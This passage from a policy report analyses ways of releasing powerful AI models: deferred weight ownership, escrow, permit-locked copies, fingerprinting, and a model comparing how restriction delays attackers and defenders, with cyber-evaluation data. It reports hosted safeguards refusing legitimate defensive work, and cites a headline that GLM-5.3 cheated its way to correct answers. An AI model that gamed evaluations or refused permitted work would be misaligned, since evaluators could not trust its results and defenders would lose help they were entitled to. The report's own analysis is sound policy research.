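After the transfer, the provider would still owe some help. At a minimum, the operator would need a version that runs without the provider's permission, the software and instructions for running it, and warnings about newly discovered flaws. The operator might also pay for patches for a set number of years.

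A government could use a similar contract for a national AI system. The provider would build the model, run it in the country's own data centre, train local staff, and hand over the weights at the end of the term.

### What the user would own

"Ownership" could mean any of four things here. The narrowest is a lasting copy that the operator may run for as long as its hardware works. A right to modify the copy would let the operator adapt the model to new equipment or repair a fault itself. A right to resell would let the operator sell the copy to another company, much as a hire-purchase customer can sell a car after the last payment. A right to continued service would require someone to keep the model running for the operator, even if the operator never held the weights.

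Resale is the hardest right for a provider to grant. The new holder would not have passed any of the tests, and the seller could keep a copy. The provider would also need to bind every holder to secrecy. According to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an alert from the American law firm Baker Donelson, companies commonly protect weights as trade secrets, if they can protect them at all. That protection depends on reasonable efforts to keep the weights secret. An operator with "lasting rights" would therefore own much less than the workshop that has paid for its machine.

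The network operator may care most about continued service, because it wants the model to work in an emergency and has no plans to sell copies. The existing arrangements closest to deferred ownership offer different parts of it, but none transfers ownership on condition of the user's good conduct.

### Release by calendar

The French company Mistral moved a model from hosted access to open weights in just over three weeks. On 6 October 2026, it opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Until then, security companies, vetted partners and public authorities would test the same model with lighter moderation and wider cyber capabilities.

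Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave the planned release date as 27 October. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on the 29th. Mistral missed the date by two days but kept its promise to publish that month.

However, the published model, which anyone can now download, was noticeably stronger than the preview that partners had started testing. Mistral had trained it for another three weeks, raising its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. By Mistral's own measurements, it also refused slightly more malicious cyber requests, about 97% compared with 95%. A deferred-ownership contract should therefore require tests of the exact version being transferred.

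The release also shows that a large organisation could run such a copy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that a compressed version needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips.

Other companies publish models after replacing them. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, and Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. This approach lets a company earn money from a model while it is new and give it away once it has lost much of its commercial value. But users cannot rely on a statement of intent, because they have no right to enforce it.

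The Business Source License turns that kind of promise into a legal term for software. The database company MariaDB introduced it, and HashiCorp adopted it in 2023 for Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud systems. Anyone may read, change and test the code, but the developer can restrict its use in live products. Each version moves to an open-source licence on a stated date, no more than four years after the developer publishes it. The developer cannot cancel this change for versions already published.

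The licence suits software whose developer fears competitors more than misuse, because everyone has the code from the first day and only their legal rights change later. A provider of a dangerous model would have to withhold the weights until the licence's change date. Four years is also a long time in AI. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 and withheld its weights for four years, users would still be waiting for them in late 2026.

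A fixed transfer date gives users certainty, but it doesn't adjust for how they behave or what evaluators learn about the model before then. A contract could set a date and let the provider postpone the transfer only if the user or the model fails a specified test.

### Weights held by a third party

Escrow protects a customer if its supplier fails. In a software escrow, the supplier gives an independent agent a copy of the source code, the readable form of the program that engineers need to repair it. The agent releases the code to the customer if a specified event occurs.

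*Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (Contreras, 2022), a chapter of a licensing textbook, includes a practical guide to these agreements by the lawyer Heather Meeker. Suppliers readily accept release if they go out of business. They are warier of release for poor maintenance, and they usually resist release for a change of ownership because that term could put off a buyer.

Escrow of model weights is "gaining traction" as AI companies fail, according to Baker Donelson. Codekeeper, which sells escrow services, suggests that customers also negotiate a right to have the weights released if the provider chooses to withdraw or replace a model. Such an agreement would give the network operator something close to a right to continued service. The escrow agent would hold the weights while the hosted service worked, so the operator's own security would matter less until the weights were released.

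Escrow has a discouraging record in ordinary software. Meeker observes that it was once ubiquitous in software licensing but has become much rarer. Suppliers often fail to update the deposit, and customers often lack the staff to use it. She considers it nearly impossible for a deposit to capture a hosted service properly. An AI deposit would have to include the software that runs the model and any filters around it, and the operator would need suitable chips ready.

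Agents are also wary of being sued. Contreras notes that any objection from the supplier will usually stop a release until a court orders it. An operator that needs the model during a blackout could not wait for a court order, so it would want very fast arbitration or a rule that the agent releases the model first and the parties argue later.

A provider's bankruptcy could also undo a half-finished transfer. In 1985 a US appeals court let a bankrupt company, Richmond Metal Finishers, cancel a technology licence even though its customer, Lubrizol, had already paid a significant amount for it. Three years later Congress changed the law to let customers keep their rights to licensed intellectual property if they continue to pay. The law firm Baker Donelson thinks this rule probably covers a licence to weights that the provider protects as trade secrets, but it may not cover a contract for access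 to a service. The network operator would therefore be at greater risk in its first year than in its second.

Meeker recommends that an escrow contract grant the customer its rights at signing but delay their use until the release. If the supplier only promises to grant the rights later, the customer may need a court to compel the grant, which judges are reluctant to do. A deferred-ownership contract could use the same wording, with the tests in place of the release.

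### Copies that ask permission

Some researchers want the provider to keep control over a copy by technical means. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, propose a format they call OML, for open-access, monetizable and loyal. It began as a white paper for Sentient, a startup that combines AI with cryptocurrency technology. In its ideal form it works as follows:

1. The owner converts a model *M* into a locked version that anyone can download.
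2. A user with a question *x* computes a short code from it, *h*(*x*), and sends the code to the owner.
3. If the owner approves, it combines the code with a secret key *k* to make a permit, *p* = σ(*h*(*x*), *k*).
4. The user gives the locked model both *x* and *p*. A valid permit produces nearly the same answer as *M*, while a missing or false one produces a useless answer.

Each permit works for only one question, so the owner can charge for each use or refuse it. The question can stay on the user's machine, and the owner cannot alter a copy it has already published. Users could fine-tune their copies with the owner's approval.

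OML would suit the licensed stage of deferred ownership. The provider could in effect repossess a copy by issuing no more permits, and could supply an unlocked version at the final transfer. Until then, the operator would depend on the provider every time it used the model.

The choice of code also trades off privacy against safety. If *h*(*x*) is a scrambled string, the owner learns nothing about the question and must decide based on who is asking. If it reveals enough for the owner to tell harmful questions from harmless ones, the user gives up some privacy.

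In a later talk, Cheng (2025), in *OML*, concedes that absolute guarantees are unattainable. Someone who can buy unlimited permits can still distil the model from its answers. Each way of building the lock has its own weakness too:

- Disguising the permit check within the code and the model makes it harder to remove but does not prevent removal.
- Secure hardware can hide the weights even from the machine's owner, but the user needs compatible equipment and must trust its manufacturer.
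- Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and its protection is mathematically provable. It also takes about 1,000 times as much computing, so an answer that normally takes two seconds could take more than half an hour.

Cheng thinks model creators would find these sacrifices impractical. A less demanding version, OML 1.0, drops the lock and relies on fingerprints, which are secret questions that the owner trains the model to answer in an unusual way. The owner can ask a suspicious online service these questions to check whether it is running the model. Researchers placed 24,576 fingerprints in an 8-billion-weight version of Llama without making it less useful.

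Fingerprints reveal a breach only after it has happened, and they miss a stolen copy that somebody uses in private. Cheng also acknowledges that once a company has the weights, the owner cannot revoke its access.

### Earned independence

A network operator might accept years of tests because the alternative is permanent dependence. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Customers who had broken no rules lost the models. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. Mistral profits from that concern, but the suspension shows the concern is reasonable.

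A copy on the operator's machines would have kept working on the day of such an order if it needed no permits from Anthropic. The government might still have banned patches, or even use of the copy. Deferred ownership would therefore protect the operator well against a provider's commercial decisions, but less fully against a government's.

Delayed ownership also gives users something to gain by behaving well. Under hosted access, a careful customer earns only permission to continue, and open weights are available to careful and careless customers alike. If lasting rights depend on security and honest reporting, a company has a reason to spend money on both.

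The provider also learns about the user before taking a step it cannot reverse. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, identity checks let in five people who meant harm. If the provider immediately gave a copy of the weights to everyone it admitted, all five would have one. If it instead monitored users for two years first and exposed four of the five, only one would reach the final stage.

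Even one attacker may be too many, since a single person can post the file for everybody. A good record is also weaker evidence of honesty than of care, because an attacker can behave well until the transfer. The attacker who remains is therefore likely to be the most patient of the five.

### Nothing to repossess

In hire purchase, repossession returns something valuable to the seller and stops the buyer from using it. A model provider does not need the file returned, because it still has the original, but it badly needs a way to stop the user from using the model. Taking back the file will not do that if the user has made another copy. This problem starts when the user receives the licensed copy, which under the operator's contract can be up to two years before the final transfer.

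Legal terms offer limited protection. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A provider could at least sue a known customer over a leak, but the court could not reverse it.

The provider could make up for some of the lost security by asking for a bond, a deposit that the customer forfeits if it leaks the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer could secretly sell its copy for $5 million. The provider puts a different fingerprint in each customer's copy, which gives it a 40% chance of tracing a leak. If the leak is traced, the customer loses its $6 million bond and future updates it expects to be worth $8 million. The expected loss from leaking is then $5.6 million, which is more than the customer would make from the sale.

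| What the customer would lose if caught | Expected loss at a 40% chance | Does it exceed the $5 million gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The bond alone, $6 million | $2.4 million | No |
| Future updates alone, $8 million | $3.2 million | No |
| Both, $14 million | $5.6 million | Yes |

The bond and the updates together deter the sale, but neither is enough alone. If the provider returned the bond at the final transfer, the customer would again gain by selling. The provider should therefore hold the bond for as long as a leak could do serious harm, which makes the customer's "ownership" less complete. Several dishonest customers could also combine their copies to weaken the fingerprints, an attack that Cheng lists. A bond would not deter a spy inside the company or a government that wants the model more than the money. Cheng makes a similar point about high-risk uses, where no payment can make up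 for the harm.

A simpler protection is to wait until comparable models are freely available before transferring the copy, because a leak would then add little risk. The copy would also be worth less to the user, who could download a substitute without passing any tests. The network operator might still want the old model if it had spent three years adapting it and checking its results, but a customer that mainly wanted the strongest model would gain little.

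Deferred ownership therefore seems most useful for models that are too risky to publish but safe enough for a small number of well-protected organisations to hold. For a model whose leak would be catastrophic, escrow with a guarantee of continued service would be better. A second approved company could take over hosting if the provider failed or withdrew the model, and the network operator could keep using it without receiving the weights.

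## Does restriction delay attackers more than defenders?

Hosted access, head starts and deferred ownership all depend on attackers getting the model later than defenders, or never. But restriction delays only people who can't get the same capability elsewhere, and some of them are defenders whom the provider has turned away. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare how long attackers and defenders would each wait for a substitute if the provider kept its model restricted.

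### Two waiting times

Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Casual misusers have few of these options, and more of them appear when access becomes easier. The defenders are a large, scattered group of software maintainers and other organisations, many of whom cannot get access to a restricted model.

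A group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, with the same small chance of success each day. Its average wait is therefore 1/λ years, and its chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Rates for separate routes add up, so if theft alone would succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year and distillation at 0.3, the combined rate is 0.8. A substitute counts only if it is good enough for the task. A model that finds flaws well may still be no use for writing patches.

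In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 12.6 months. Defenders have a rate of 0.70, an average wait of about 17 months. He chose both numbers for illustration. They give these results after one year:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute under restriction | Share of the full capability that immediate release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 0.39 |
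| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | Almost none | Nearly 1 |

Releasing a model helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, because fewer defenders would have found a substitute without it. It helps casual misusers most, because they had no substitute.

Commey also measures each group's total time with the capability, giving later years less weight. The total is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes and ρ is the annual discount rate. At his discount rate of 0.35, restriction leaves sophisticated attackers with the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders with 1.90. Access from the first day would give either group 2.86. At any discount rate, restriction leaves attackers with more access time than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster.

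### Why faster attackers don't settle the question

Commey stresses that this result alone does not favour release. It compares only access, and a decision about release also depends on what each group does with the capability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders would prevent $10 million of harm with the full capability, while sophisticated attackers would cause $8 million and casual misusers $3 million. After a year, release would prevent $5 million more harm than restriction (0.50 × 10) but cause $6.1 million more (0.39 × 8 + 3). Restriction would be better, even though attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. If casual misusers caused only $1 million of harm, release would be better by about $0.9 million, before counting any lasting damage from released weights, which nobody can recall.

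The rates can also favour restriction directly, if attackers find substitutes more slowly than defenders. In Commey's example, attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, release would add 0.82 of the capability for attackers and only 0.22 for defenders. Commey uses the example to show that attackers will not necessarily find substitutes faster, as they do in his baseline.

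In a simple version of his model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, there may be a tipping point beyond which release becomes the better choice. The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) is the discounted share of the time that sophisticated attackers would have a substitute under restriction. If release became the better choice once that share passed 75%, the tipping point would be a rate of 1.05 a year, only slightly above the baseline. If the share had to pass 90%, the rate would be 3.15 a year, or an average wait of less than four months for a substitute. Some situations have no tipping point, because casual misuse or irreversible harm outweighs everything else.

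### Four policies compared

Commey's full model scores four release policies by their benefits, such as privacy and competition, minus the harm from attacks and the lasting harm from an irreversible release. Higher scores are better, but they have no natural unit. He also compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Score at the baseline | Combinations in which it was best |
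|---|---|---|
| Controlled access, hosted or gated | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Access for selected defenders, then public release with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The safeguards matter even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. At baseline, they deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 13%.

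The percentages in the last column depend on the ranges Commey chose, and he warns against reading them as probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. The best window at the baseline was 1.72 years, close to the two-year limit he had set, so it is not a recommended length. It is far longer than the 12 or 24 weeks that the game by Landolt and colleagues suggested for Mythos Preview.

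In this model, the harm that casual misusers would do affects the case for control more than the speed of sophisticated attackers does. Controlled access's share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of attackers' substitution speeds, relative to defenders', to 12.9% in the fastest. It rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of casual misuse to 38.2% in the highest.

### The chance that a head start works

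A defender-first window succeeds in Commey's model if the selected defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the defenders' deployment rate, λ the attackers' substitution rate and τ the length of the window in years. The probability density for defenders finishing at time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*), and the chance that attackers still lack a substitute then is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and integrating from zero to τ gives

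chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat attackers given unlimited time, and the second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

The table below applies this formula, Commey's Proposition 5. The 12.6-month wait for attackers and the 4.8-month deployment time are his baseline values, and the other values are illustrative.

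| Attackers' average wait | Three-month window, defenders average 3 months | Six-month window, defenders average 3 months | Three-month window, defenders average 4.8 months | Six-month window, defenders average 4.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 57% | 74% | 42% | 60% |
| 6.5 months (λ = 1.85) | 53% | 65% | 38% | 51% |
| 4 months (λ = 3) | 47% | 55% | 34% | 43% |

A longer window helps less when attackers are quick. When defenders take three months on average (μ = 4), doubling the window from three months to six adds 17 percentage points to the success rate in the first row and only 8 in the last. Even an endless window would succeed 57% of the time against attackers who wait four months on average. In one of Commey's examples, slow defenders (μ = 0.5) face fast attackers (λ = 4), and a full year's window succeeds only 11% of the time.

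Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has tried a much shorter window. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners would get access first, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its controls. With μ = 4 and λ = 0.95, the formula gives a two-week window a 14% chance of success. A few partners may have fixed important flaws in that time, but most defenders could hardly have started.

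The formula leaves out faulty patches and leaks by the selected defenders, both of which would lower the chance of success. It also assumes that attackers have the same chance of finding a substitute every day, so some find one in the first week. If every attacker instead took exactly four months to find one, a three-month window would succeed 63% of the time with μ = 4, compared with 47% in the table.

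### How far behind open models are

Nobody can directly observe when attackers obtain a substitute for a restricted model. The closest public measure is how long open models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

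For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because they pass if they come out ahead in at least 5% of resampled results. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher outright, the gap would have been six months. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies with closed models don't always release their most capable ones. Both facts suggest that the true gap is longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

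*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

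The substitutes were also cheap. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices.

AISI's result did not show whether open models would match the large jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 has since closed much of the gap on at least one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 56. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview.

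Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in open ones being seen as dangerous, but other evaluators also found GLM-5.3 strong. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks to carry out in simulated networks. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model refused none and completed three, Irregular's best result for an open model. In a separate test of finding software flaws, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, so some scores may overstate the model's skill on unfamiliar software. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity.

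Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, also estimates the lead at about six months. He expects it to last and to leave time for a warning before equally dangerous open models appear. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders.

If attackers had to wait for open models, a lag of four to seven months would mean a rate of 1.7 to 3 a year, well above Commey's baseline of 0.95. Commey cautions against converting the lag to a rate, because the time between two releases differs from the time an attacker needs to get a model and use it. Attackers could be faster if they have stolen weights or distilled a restricted model. OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts at distillation, but we can't tell from the number of attempts how many succeeded. Attackers could also be slower if the open model is not good enough at the tasks they care about.

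### When everyone gets the same substitute

An open model reaches defenders on the same day as attackers. Commey's model treats each group's search as independent and so leaves out this kind of shared event, but his rule for adding routes shows roughly what it does. Suppose, with an invented rate, that comparable open models arrive twice a year on average and that every group can use them. The rates rise to 2.95 for sophisticated attackers, 2.70 for defenders and 2 for casual misusers. Publishing the restricted model immediately would then add the following shares of the full capability:

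| Group | After three months | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Defenders | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Casual misusers | 0.61 | 0.14 |

After a year, whether a model was restricted or released makes little difference to anyone. The dispute is mostly about the first few months, and even then the difference between attackers and defenders is small. This also weakens the claim that casual misusers gain nearly everything from a release, because that is true only while no open model can do what they want.

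Attackers and defenders who receive the same model weights may not be equally able to use them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3, and a criminal group with money can rent those more easily than a small hospital can. Commey also examined the case where both sides receive weights at the same moment but need time to put them to use. In that case, immediate release with safeguards did better than a defender-first window only when defenders were ready sooner than sophisticated attackers.

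### How fast defenders put protection in place

Mozilla's patching shows that μ can be high. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months. If a defender like Mozilla needed a month on average (μ = 12), a three-month window would succeed 89% of the time against attackers at Commey's baseline and 78% against attackers who wait four months on average.

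Volunteer projects are much slower. By Anthropic's count, 164 days after 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched at most 39% of the flaws it had reported by that date, which would mean a μ of no more than about 1.1 a year. At that rate, a six-month window succeeds 34% of the time against baseline attackers and 23% of the time against the faster ones. These figures would be higher if maintainers patched some flaws without announcing it, and lower if they included the time users take to install patches.

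The choice of defenders can therefore matter more than the length of the window: Mozilla gets more out of three months than the volunteers get out of six. Even so, some Firefox users are slow to update. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that, to protect these users, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix.

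Patches can also help attackers, an effect that Commey's model omits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. It did the same with eight of 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Attackers no longer need a restricted model to do this. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into one-click exploits when the fixes were visible in Firefox's public code but not yet available to users as an update. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

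A head start that produces many patches may therefore also give attackers new material. It still helps users who install the patches within days, but it can leave slower users worse off for a while. People disagree about open models over the same difference in speed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replied that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change tactics in a week.

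### Defenders whom the safeguards refuse

Restriction can delay defenders even after a provider has given them access. Commey recounts that after the July attack, hosted models would not analyse Hugging Face's records of more than 17,000 attacker actions because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face still recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards, and that defenders have a vetted model of their own ready for work those safeguards block.

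Some security researchers similarly complain that the limits of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI's own tests support this complaint for offensive work. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% of advanced requests through Blue, while the specialised model in the Red tier completed 95% of the same advanced requests. In a later test of writing exploits for known flaws, GPT-6 Astra refused every task under Blue and GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to kv.by's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*.

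OpenAI answers that most defenders don't need to write exploits, and that those who do should use Red. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. The company also tries to reach organisations that will never join. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a scheme in which approved partners build OpenAI's models into their own security products and services. Axios names IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco among the firms involved. OpenAI says it is using computing power to find and patch open-source flaws for free, and has announced a $1 billion initiative to support people who protect power grids and water systems.

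This is a reasonable answer for companies, which can apply for Red or buy a partner's product. It does little for independent researchers, who cannot apply for Red and may not be able to prove a flaw through a partner's service. They can download GLM-5.3 as easily as an attacker can, so Blue does not leave them with weaker exploit tools than attackers who rely on open models. But they lose the six or seven months' lead that closed models might have given them, and they need hardware or a willing host to run GLM-5.3.

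The refusal figures cover only the requests that OpenAI chose to test, so they do not show how often Blue interrupts ordinary defensive work.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Commey lists six quantities that his model needs and nobody has measured. The table adds who could record each one and what result would strengthen the case for restriction.

| Quantity | Who could record it | Result that would favour restriction |
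|---|---|---|
| Time until sophisticated attackers have an adequate substitute | Incident investigators, by identifying the model used | A long wait |
| Time and cost for excluded defenders to get a substitute they can legally use | Surveys of maintainers, hospitals and small firms | A short wait at low cost |
| Time from a defender's access to working protection | Early-access partners and software makers | Much less time than attackers need |
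| Harm by attackers who could act only because of a public release | Police and incident investigators | Serious harm |
| Extra protection from wide participation, and the relative cost of attack and defence | Open-source projects and independent evaluators | Little extra protection, with attack cheaper than defence |
| How often hosted safeguards block legitimate work, and how long an exception takes | Providers, from their own records | Rare refusals and quick exceptions |

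Providers could start by publishing the last of these, since they already handle the requests and appeals. The time attackers need is the hardest to measure because theft and distillation happen in secret, and investigators may find only the failed attempts. Measuring casual misuse deserves as much effort because it strongly affects Commey's results.

For each new model, he also wants a record of when the provider announced it, when hosted access began, when the weights appeared and when each group could actually use them. Defenders' progress needs to be recorded just as carefully. On 6 November, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) said that Mozilla had released fixes for many of the flaws. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, said that the owners had patched all of them. Neither account gives the number of users who had installed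 the fixes, which determines whether the head start protected anyone.

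## Who keeps the system safe after it changes hands?

A user who takes over a copy of a model must also keep it safe or pay someone else to do so. Deferred ownership seems to offer a solution, because people tend to look after things they expect to own.

Studies of taxis, company cars and farmland give that idea some support, but they mainly concern upkeep that benefits the owner. Much of the safety maintenance on an AI model protects other people.

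### Why tenants put off repairs

A tenant who plans to leave next year gains little from repairing the roof. Vernon Henderson and Yannis Ioannides included this problem in *A Model of Housing Tenure Choice* (1983). A landlord cannot observe everything a tenant does to a house, or charge for it, so tenants put more wear on houses than owners would, and rents rise to cover it. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else bears part of the cost.

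Someone buying an asset in instalments has more reason to look after it than a tenant, but may never complete the purchase. Suppose a piece of upkeep costs 10 and will be worth 15 to whoever owns the asset later, but nothing to the buyer before then. A buyer who expects to complete the purchase with probability *p* gains 15*p* on average, so the upkeep is worthwhile to them only if *p* is above two thirds. If the upkeep also gives the buyer a benefit of 4 before the transfer, the threshold falls to 40%.

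When a house buyer drops out, the seller gets the benefit of any repairs. If the sale has a 50% chance of going through, a repair that costs 10 is worth 7.5 each to the buyer and the seller. Neither would pay for it alone, but both would gain from sharing the cost.

Ownership can also encourage the wrong investments. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service such as a prison itself. A private contractor keeps what it saves, so it has strong reasons both to improve the service and to cut costs. It may hire guards with less training if the contract allows, because the prisoners bear most of the consequences.

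*Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (Hart, 2003) extends the argument to a company that builds a facility and then runs it. The company will spend more on construction that lowers its running costs, even when that makes the building worse for the people who use it. The arrangement works best if the government can specify or measure the quality of the service. By the same reasoning, a user that expects to own a model may invest heavily in it and still remove a safeguard that slows its staff down.

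### Taxis and company cars

Some New York taxi drivers own their cabs and others lease them for long periods, which gave Schneider (2010), in *Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts*, a way to compare the two. Finance Professor Blog's *SSRN-Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts* (2009) quotes these figures from his 2008 working paper:

| Outcome in 2005 | Lessees compared with owner-drivers | Share of the lessees' total that Schneider attributed to moral hazard |
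|---|---|---|
| Accidents per mile | 62% more | 18% |
| Driving violations per mile | 64% more | 34% |
| Failed vehicle inspections | 67% higher rate | 30% |

Careful drivers may be more likely to buy a taxi, so the raw gaps overstate the effect of leasing. To correct for this, Schneider compared drivers with similar characteristics, used differences between communities in how common it is to own a taxi, and followed 1,130 drivers who switched from leasing to owning. All three methods gave similar results.

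For every 100 accidents owner-drivers have, lessees have 162 over the same distance, and moral hazard accounts for about 29 of the 62 extra accidents, or nearly half. By the same calculation, it accounts for 50 of the 67 extra failed inspections, or about three quarters. Leasing therefore seems to explain more of the difference in the taxis' condition than of the difference in accidents.

The relationship between the two parties also matters. *Do Social Connections Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Jackson and Schneider, 2011) found that drivers who leased from someone born in the same country as them had outcomes almost half a standard deviation better than those of other lessees.

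Leased company cars in Israel come closer to deferred ownership, because the driver may have an option to buy the car. In *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in the Leasing Market*, Weisburd, Bird and Benporath studied what happened when the tax rate on company cars rose by 110%, which made it more attractive to leave the lease and buy the car. According to a draft of the paper, drivers who were likely to use the option then had 0.5 fewer at-fault accidents a year, compared with drivers who were not. The standard error was 0.25, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one accident a year.

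In the paper's model, a low purchase price encourages the driver to look after the car in ways no contract can specify, because the driver expects to keep it. A provider that wants a user to maintain an AI model should likewise set a low final payment and achievable conditions for transfer.

Leases can also get drivers to take good care of cars they have no prospect of owning. The draft notes that American leases impose strict maintenance requirements. *Leasing, Lemons, and Moral Hazard* seeks to explain why used cars that were leased when new sell for more than those that were bought. One reason is that owners are keener to sell cars that have given them trouble, whereas leased cars come back whether they are good or bad. The higher price therefore doesn't prove that lessees take better care of their cars.

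*The Role and Growth of New-Car Leasing* (Johnson, Schneider and Waldman, 2014) attributes part of the growth in leasing to cars becoming more reliable. When a car needs less maintenance, a careless driver can cost the leasing company less.

### Tenant farmers

Neglect of farmland can take years to show. *Land Tenure and the Adoption of Conservation Practices* (Soule, Tegene and Wiebe, 2000) used 1996 data on 941 American corn growers and distinguished cash-renters, who pay a fixed rent, from share-renters, who give the landlord part of the harvest.

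They also separated practices by how soon they pay off. Conservation tillage, which disturbs the soil less than ordinary ploughing, can save money immediately. Cash-renters were less likely than owners to use it, but share-renters were not. Grassed waterways and contour farming pay off only over the long term, and both kinds of tenant were less likely than owners to adopt them, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's summary (2001). These results are close to what the theory predicts.

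Newer data fit the theory less well. *Farmland Rental and Conservation Practice Adoption* (Burnett, Szmurlo and Callahan, 2024) examined surveys from 2011 to 2021 covering corn, soybeans, cotton, barley and sorghum. It found little systematic difference in conservation practices between owned and cash-rented fields, even for expensive long-term measures such as terraces and grassed waterways. Share-renters were less likely than owners to plant cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests. This gap was statistically significant for corn in 2016, soybeans in 2018 and barley in 2019.

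Burnett and colleagues suggest several reasons tenants may behave like owners. Many leases renew automatically every year, and a 2014 survey found that tenants had rented about 28% of farmland acres for more than ten years. A farmer with a bad reputation may struggle to rent land from anyone else nearby. The government also spends more than $5 billion a year encouraging conservation, and makes some payments conditional on it.

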